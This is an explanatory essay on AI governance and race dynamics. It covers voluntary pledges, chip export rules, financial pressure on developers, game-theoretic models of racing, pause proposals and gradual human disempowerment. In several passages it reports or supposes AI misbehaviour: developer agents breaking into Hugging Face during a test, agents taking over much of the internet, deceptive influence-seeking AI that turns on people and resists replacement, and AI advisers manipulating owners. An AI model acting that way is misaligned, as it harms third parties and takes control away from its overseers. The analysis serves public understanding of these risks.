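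CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* accurately calls the standards voluntary. A board could in theory enforce them against its own chief executive. OpenAI's directors went further in 2023 and fired theirs, but most of them lost their seats, which may discourage other boards. A company can also delay outside scrutiny by reporting incidents late. OpenAI learned of the Australian break-in in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

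Ordinary law may prove a stronger check than the pledge. A legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face incident, and a court can award damages whether or not a company has made a pledge. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models in advance have not become law.

### Controlling the chips

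The US government acts more forcefully when it can reach a company through its suppliers. Earlier export controls kept many of the best chips out of China, but Chinese developers could still rent time on chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*).

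The rule affects Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot has no contract with the US government and does not answer to American regulators. The chips it rents come from the American company Nvidia, and the US government can attach conditions to their use. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost access to these chips entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

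That estimate is for a complete loss of access, but the rule requires a licence and may leave some access. It is too early to see any effect on Moonshot's releases. Even if the rule works as intended, it will slow Moonshot without giving Washington any say over what the company builds or whether it publishes the result.

### What a company owes

Investors and suppliers can limit a company's choices without giving it orders. On 2 November 2026, ahead of a stock market listing, Anthropic filed financial documents that disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* reports that about $214 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, and that some payments run until 2045.

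Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter. At that rate, $68 billion a year, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, or ten without the conditional part. The burden may be lighter than this suggests, because quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, but quarter-to-quarter growth had dropped from about 144% to 47%. The commitments would be quite manageable if growth held at 47% a quarter, which would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but not if growth stopped.

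Suppose Anthropic's tests revealed a serious problem in a new model, and the company wanted to delay its release for six months. Anthropic would still owe most of its computing payments but would have no revenue from the new model. It would have to find the money, perhaps from investors who had bought shares expecting rapid growth. Computing costs have already changed its results quickly. After a profit in the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

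Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its directors may therefore choose to give up revenue for safety, but the company must still pay its bills. By Görgen's count, about 80 of the 261 pages in its prospectus concern risks, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Disclosing these risks to investors does not reduce what Anthropic owes.

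The filing does not show an investor or supplier overruling Anthropic, so the evidence for this kind of pressure is indirect. The Pentagon dispute shows that the company could still turn down money, but the agreement it put at risk was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small amount for a company of its size. The ban on dealing with military contractors was much more dangerous. In evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Such a threat gives more leverage over a company with larger fixed commitments.

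### Voters and land

Data centres need land, water and electricity, which gives local residents a say over them that they do not have over the models inside. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They sided against the data centres almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

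Voters won these clear victories over some of the richest companies in the world through ordinary local ballots. But they were mostly opposing higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, not voting on who should control AI. A developer that loses in one town can also look for another, or rent computing power from a company that already has data centers. Local votes could hold back the whole industry only if enough places did the same to make the remaining sites scarce or expensive.

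### What a company can decide alone

A leading developer can still decide alone what to train, how closely to monitor it, when to release it and how much to tell outsiders. It can dismiss a few employees who object. No challenger in these clashes took such a decision away from a developer. Hegseth came closest when he threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but he chose to exclude the company instead.

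A developer needs other people's consent to keep its staff, obtain chips, build on a particular site or raise money. Its customers can also leave if they dislike its terms and have other suppliers. All these people can do the developer great harm by refusing to deal with it, but refusal is a crude way to influence a company. Voters who reject a data centre have no say in how its owner tests a model, and a government that withholds chips may delay a dangerous model and a harmless one equally.

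A developer's refusal applies only to its own models. Anthropic could decide that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, but it had no power to decide this for the companies that replaced it. Developers' calls for an industry-wide slowdown face the same difficulty, because one developer cannot make the others slow down.

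## Why can a developer that wants to slow down not simply do so?

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, yet they kept building it. Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, writes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026) that the companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both say they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China. Rhodes calls this powerlessness an illusion.

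His summary is close to what the people involved have said. In June, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's later answer for the government: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

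Such statements may be excuses, but they may also be sincere. In a race, each competitor goes faster than it would like because it expects the others to go fast. A developer in that position could badly want to slow down and still have good reason not to.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will choose. If both slow down, they have time to make their systems safe, and each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it wins most of the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

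| Choices | Payoffs to A and B | Payoffs with a shared loss d |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 and 1 | 4 − d and 1 − d |
| A slows down, B races | 1 and 4 | 1 − d and 4 − d |
| Both race | 2 and 2 | 2 − d and 2 − d |

Without the shared loss, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI companies in the summer of 2026.

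The basic game leaves out the danger that makes people want to slow down. Let d be the expected loss from an AI disaster, its probability multiplied by its harm, and suppose both developers suffer this loss if either one races. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 − d by racing, so slowing down is better once d exceeds 1. But if B races, A gets 1 − d by slowing down and 2 − d by racing. Racing is still better by 1, however large d is, because slowing down alone does not reduce A's expected loss.

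Once d exceeds 1, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both developers slow down and one where both race. In either case, neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. With d at 5, they could still be stuck racing, even though each would get −3 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed down.

The outcome they reach depends on trust. Suppose A thinks B will slow down with probability p. Slowing down then gives A an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p)(1 − d), and racing gives p(4 − d) + (1 − p)(2 − d). The difference is pd − 1, so A should slow down if p is greater than 1/d. A developer that sees more danger therefore needs less trust, though it always needs some. When d is 2, A has to think B more likely than not to slow down. When d is 5, any probability above one in five is enough.

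B's word alone may not earn that trust, since B benefits if A slows down, whatever B intends to do. Inspectors who could check B's training runs would be more convincing. They would also shorten the time B could race in secret, so A would risk less by slowing down first and could speed up again if B cheated.

The game also shows why agreement among worried people might not be enough. A developer that puts d below 1 will race even if it is sure its rival will slow down, and some powerful people see little danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Rhodes describes a conference at which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed slowing down and put President Trump on speakerphone to tell the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax". Inspection would not change these people's choices. They would slow down only if they became more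 worried or if someone made racing less attractive to them.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Real AI races have more than two developers, and each chooses how careful to be as well as how fast to go. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models such a race.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

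A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the n teams lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams, so it gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

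Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes disaster more likely here. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The second team would have to reduce its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it, and prefers to let the leader win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore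 set its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

Adding teams increases the danger when teams know nothing about capabilities and when they know every team's capability. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

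AI companies in 2026 know a good deal about one another because they publish test results and anyone can try their released models, although each company keeps its newest models private. Their situation is therefore closer to the case of full knowledge, in which a developer with a narrow lead can take few precautions without risking that lead.

This may count against inspection, since inspectors could reveal how close a rival is. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this problem but noted that secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach. Ideally, inspectors would report a company's precautions without revealing how capable its models are, but this may be hard to arrange because the precautions a model needs depend on what it can do.

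The percentages follow from invented values of µ and e, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the race has a single finishing line and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, while the race was still going on. The teams in the model cannot make agreements or punish anyone who breaks them, whereas AI companies spent much of 2026 asking for ways to do both.

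### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic had once promised to be careful whatever its rivals did. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company committed not to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused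 would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that sharply accelerates AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

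The first promise closely resembles the leader's strategy in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. The second is a promise to slow down if everyone else does, and everyone slowing down is the better stable outcome of the two-developer game. But Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous situation in both models. In situations that neither promise covers, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its board and a separate trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway.

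GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that the revision did not loosen Anthropic's existing safeguards. Anthropic also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk of its models. The dispute is mainly about whether it broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the revision, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the mast, leaving itself no way to abandon its commitments later. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him in just those terms more than a dozen times.

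Whoever is right in that argument, Anthropic could change its promise when circumstances changed. A competitor deciding whether to slow down therefore has to assume that any company's voluntary promise may change too.

### Asking for a way to slow down together

In June, Anthropic proposed a firmer arrangement through its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. Leading laboratories would slow down or pause together, and each could verify that its rivals had done so and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead.

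Employees across the industry took up the idea on 28 July in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. A day later the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

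The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

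Over a thousand insiders, then, believed they were in something like the two-developer game. Their view deserves weight because they know the pressure firsthand, but many of them also have careers and money that depend on their companies continuing.

Three weeks later, OpenAI did slow down on its own. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and tests suggesting that its forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the company was overhauling its research and training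 systems.

A developer can pause some of its work without waiting for a government or a rival. But OpenAI had its own reasons to pause. If its agents break into another company, OpenAI faces lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so a developer that races bears part of the loss alone. The pause was also brief and partial, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after announcing the pause. A company can bear a two-week pause much more easily than the year or two that Amodei would soon ask for.

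On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also feared that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because earlier models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

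Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it kept its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and even the full plan would not halt training.

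Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies will do, because in the two-developer game even a developer that intends to race would like everyone to agree to slow down.

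Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because a company gives up some secrecy and makes a broken promise easier to discover. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them. Setting a common pace is harder, partly because of competition law. Companies are least willing to pause alone, but according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doing so raises little legal concern, because American antitrust cases of this kind depend on an agreement between competitors. The legal risk may grow as companies commit more firmly to pausing together.

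### Could the companies just stop?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected the big laboratories of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Karpf does not want the companies to police themselves, and argues that regulation can change what is profitable for them.

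A company that says it cannot slow down without the government should welcome the government's help. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose positions they support in public, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company would need audits to trust its rivals, so opposing them makes the appeal for coordination less convincing. However, OpenAI might have objected only to those proposals and still have wanted a national or international system.

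By Amodei's account, Anthropic continues developing AI partly because of a judgement about safety, which competition does not force on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November essay outlining legislation, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be built safely. He does not say that Anthropic is unable to stop, and writes that "we would stop" if it ever came to believe otherwise about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

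People inside Anthropic disagree about that judgement. The researcher Jacob Coxon left rather than contribute to a race he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was running responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

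The companies' best reply is that one company's pause would change little. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. The delay did not ruin Anthropic, which Karpf described as the leader in September 2026. But Anthropic was a small company when it held Claude back, and a six-month delay today would hurt it far more.

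How much one developer reduces the danger by slowing down also depends on how much each racer adds to it. In the two-developer game, a single racer causes as much expected loss as two. If instead each racer adds half of that loss, d/2, a developer that slows down avoids d/2 and gives up 1, whatever the other does, so it should slow down alone once d exceeds 2. If ten developers each added a tenth of the danger and gave up the same amount by slowing down, d would have to exceed 10.

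Accidents like the Hugging Face break-in fit this second version fairly well. OpenAI's agents caused it, so OpenAI could make a repetition less likely by pausing, even if nobody else did. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and each of them could do the same. The first version fits better if the main fear is that someone will build an AI system that improves itself beyond anyone's control. One careless developer would be enough to cause that, and a careful company that stopped might only change who built it first. "It would change little" is therefore a much better reason to refuse a long halt in frontier research than a pause for repairs.

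Amodei's hopes for Anthropic are also hard to reconcile with this reply. He argues that a company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract the same recruits and customers. If a company can influence its rivals in this way, its decision to slow down might influence them too. He adds that the example works best when the company is in the lead. A long pause could end that lead, so a leader might do the most good with short, visible delays that rivals could match.

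Governments have more power over the pace of AI development than Bessent's answer suggests. In early summer 2026, Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. These measures restricted access to existing models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. But they applied to two rivals in the same season, which neither company could have arranged alone.

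China remains the hardest part of the problem, because American officials cannot impose a pause there. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi trailed the best public closed models by 93 days. Roughly speaking, if every American developer stopped for three months and Moonshot kept up its pace, the gap in public models would nearly close. A two-week pause would close about a seventh of it.

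## How could people lose control without anyone gaining it?

Organizations that use AI face competitive pressure, as AI companies do. A retailer may feel pressure to let software choose its suppliers before its rivals do, and an army may feel the same pressure to replace its analysts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such decisions, each sensible on its own, could add up to a permanent loss of human influence. This would not require a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an AI system that seeks power.

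Their argument makes six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, people will have less influence of either sort, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
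4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the rest.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to stay alive.

People use explicit influence deliberately, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or paying more for goods they approve of. They also have implicit influence because institutions need their work. A government that wants tax revenue has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if its ministers don't care about them. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

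Much of people's explicit influence depends on institutions needing their work. A strike is a deliberate act, but it hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. An election result takes effect because officials and soldiers, who are citizens themselves, carry it out.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But they argue that all of those states still ran on human labour, which left people some influence and meant that a state would eventually collapse if it failed to meet basic human needs. Automation could remove that limit on how badly a state can treat people.

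### An economy that needs fewer workers

In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Most of a café's customers have money to buy coffee because someone pays them to work.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks that machines could not do. AI might learn those tasks too. A company that checked every decision its AI made would be slower than a rival that did not. Training a human expert takes years, whereas running another copy of an AI system requires only more computing power. Employers who hire people must also obey labour laws and pay social security contributions, and few such rules apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate.

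Wages might give no early warning. Kulveit and colleagues, building on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

In an invented example, output grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 6%. The amount of land stays the same, and everyone, including workers, spends a tenth of their income on it.

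| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share of output | 60% | 6% |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 60 |
| Total spending on land | 10 | 100 |
| Workers' spending on land | 6 | 6 |
| Workers' share of the land | 60% | 6% |

Workers earn as much as before and can buy more of anything AI has made cheap. But they receive only 6% of all income, so companies have much less reason to make what workers want. This is relative disempowerment, in which people may remain wealthy in absolute terms but lose influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy as a whole is rich.

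Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment when people need something in fixed supply. In the example, total spending on land has grown tenfold, so its price has too, and the workers can afford only a tenth as much of it. People need land to grow food. Automated companies might also outbid them for energy and raw materials. Businesses might then stop making goods that few people could afford, even while entertainment stayed cheap and plentiful.

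### Would owning capital preserve influence?

The example leaves out the 940 units of output that don't go to workers. If AI systems own nothing, people will receive all of it as owners of capital. Tom Davidson, who led the work on AI-enabled coups, therefore finds the economic argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, he accepts that human wages would disappear but expects income from capital to replace them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Competition also gives owners no reason to hand their property to AI, because they can let an AI system make money unsupervised and keep the proceeds.

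In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection. He takes Cowen to assume that people will own, and therefore control, every AI system, so any threat must come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Mowshowitz replies that the argument for gradual disempowerment assumes no such coordination. He expects many owners to set up their AI systems to act on their own, because owners who insist on supervising them will lose to those who don't.

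Someone who owns an unsupervised company still receives its profits. To control it, as Chin and colleagues define control, the owner must also be able to give it a different goal and reliably get results. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how owners could receive the profits without having control. In his scenario, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. The scenario depends on dishonest advisers, so it does not answer Davidson's argument about owners whose AI is loyal.

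Owners can also lose out to other people. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from an essay by Millidge. A modern investor can reduce this danger by buying shares in the whole market. But shares have value only while courts and police enforce property rights. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which people are too weak to preserve their property rights.

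Most people own little capital. If a tenth of the population owned all the capital in the example, that tenth's share of income would rise from at least 40% to at least 94%. Capital ownership is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose economic influence, but it would do little for people who own almost nothing. Davidson agrees that power would become much more concentrated. This could happen through ordinary market activity, without the plotting that a coup requires.

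### Culture that spreads without people

Kulveit and colleagues also treat culture as something that evolves, with beliefs, stories and habits competing to spread. Some spread because they help people, while others exploit psychological weaknesses. Until now the harm has been limited because an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear along with that community. If AI systems created, passed on and selected most of what circulates, ideas that are ruinous for people could still spread widely.

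An early and fairly harmless example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed some users a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People found Sydney interesting, so users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. By 2025, a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

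People might have a rich culture of their own and still lose influence over the wider culture. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider reach than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

Davidson replies that people with money would still decide what to consume, even if AI produced all of it. Those who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. He does not consider this argument conclusive, and it works only if people keep their economic power. It also relies on people's preferences to steer culture well, although culture shapes those preferences.

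### A state that can do without its citizens

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed governments to become more inclusive and responsive. For example, a state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a state that lives on taxes from AI profits.

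People could lose control without any ruler planning it. A ministry may automate because AI handles cases faster, and an army may automate because its rivals have. As AI replaces officials and soldiers, fewer people remain who could question an order. Elections may continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. The law could become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand it.

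Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working, which automation would also weaken. The comparison with oil states has limits too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a new source of revenue need not undo established institutions. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, whereas a heavily automated state might not need its citizens' work.

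Rich countries also support many people who do not work. A reader raised this point in the comments on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), which answers common objections. Another reader replied that workers care about these people, who are often their relatives. If institutions no longer needed anyone's work, everybody would depend on similar goodwill from whoever still held power.

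### How one failure causes another

A healthy institution can sometimes correct a failing one, as when a state regulates a harmful industry. But institutions can also influence each other for the worse. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and they could spend more on it as their profits grew.

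A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. In the numerical example, a government could restore the workers' 60% share by taking 540 of the owners' 940 units, a tax of about 57%, and paying them to the workers. The workers would then depend on the state for nine-tenths of their income, while the state no longer depended on them. If a later government stopped the payments, they could not retaliate by withholding taxes or labour. Similarly, a state that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read and watched.

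In *Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that experts tend to assume some institution outside their own field will solve the problem. An economist may expect the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist expects prosperity to keep voters powerful. Each may be right about their own field, but both solutions could fail together.

### Where the idea came from

Christiano suggested in 2019 why delegating to AI might go wrong even while every measurement looked good. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. It can show what would persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints. Christiano expected machine learning to make shortcuts like suppressing complaints much more effective.

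People would correct these failures at first, but eventually the whole system would become too complex for them to understand. Many of them would still be getting richer, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper".

His essay also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them get it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them might turn on people at the same time. Well before then, it could already be too late to undo the delegation. Speaking to AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the situation to having 100 billion employees who did not want to be replaced and could stop anyone who tried.

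These stories described what would happen if researchers failed to align AI with its users' intentions. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, looked instead at competition between companies. In his main story, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs. The most automated companies make deals faster, trade more and more with each other, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People enjoy cheap goods and cannot show a court that the companies have harmed them. By the time people understand that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Production then gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

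Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind. The ending is the same each time because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates further. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing one company or AI system might therefore change little, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

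Critch's story does not establish that aligned AI would lead to the same outcome. In the story, the companies' true objectives are opaque even to their own boards. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate and trade quickly, but it would have good reason not to use up the oxygen they breathe. Competition would have to be fierce enough to override that reason, and Critch does not show that it would be.

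In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues added an explanation of why institutions have served people until now, and so of what automation might take away. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual path, summarised in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Her "Perfect Storm" combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each harm is less severe than a takeover, but together they wear down society's resilience until a chain of events causes irreversible collapse. Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' they may keep working, and even look prosperous, after they have stopped serving people. A government that watched only for growing disorder could miss that change.

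### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts are unlikely to unfold as described because the people in them hardly react. In both, each change makes the next one worse, and nothing provokes a response strong enough to slow or reverse the process. He regards this as a form of technological determinism, the family of views that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it.

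In his view, people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people might turn against AI because they blamed it for layoffs that had other causes. Interpretations can also lead people to organise, as Marx's analysis of industrial capitalism did for both workers' movements and their opponents.

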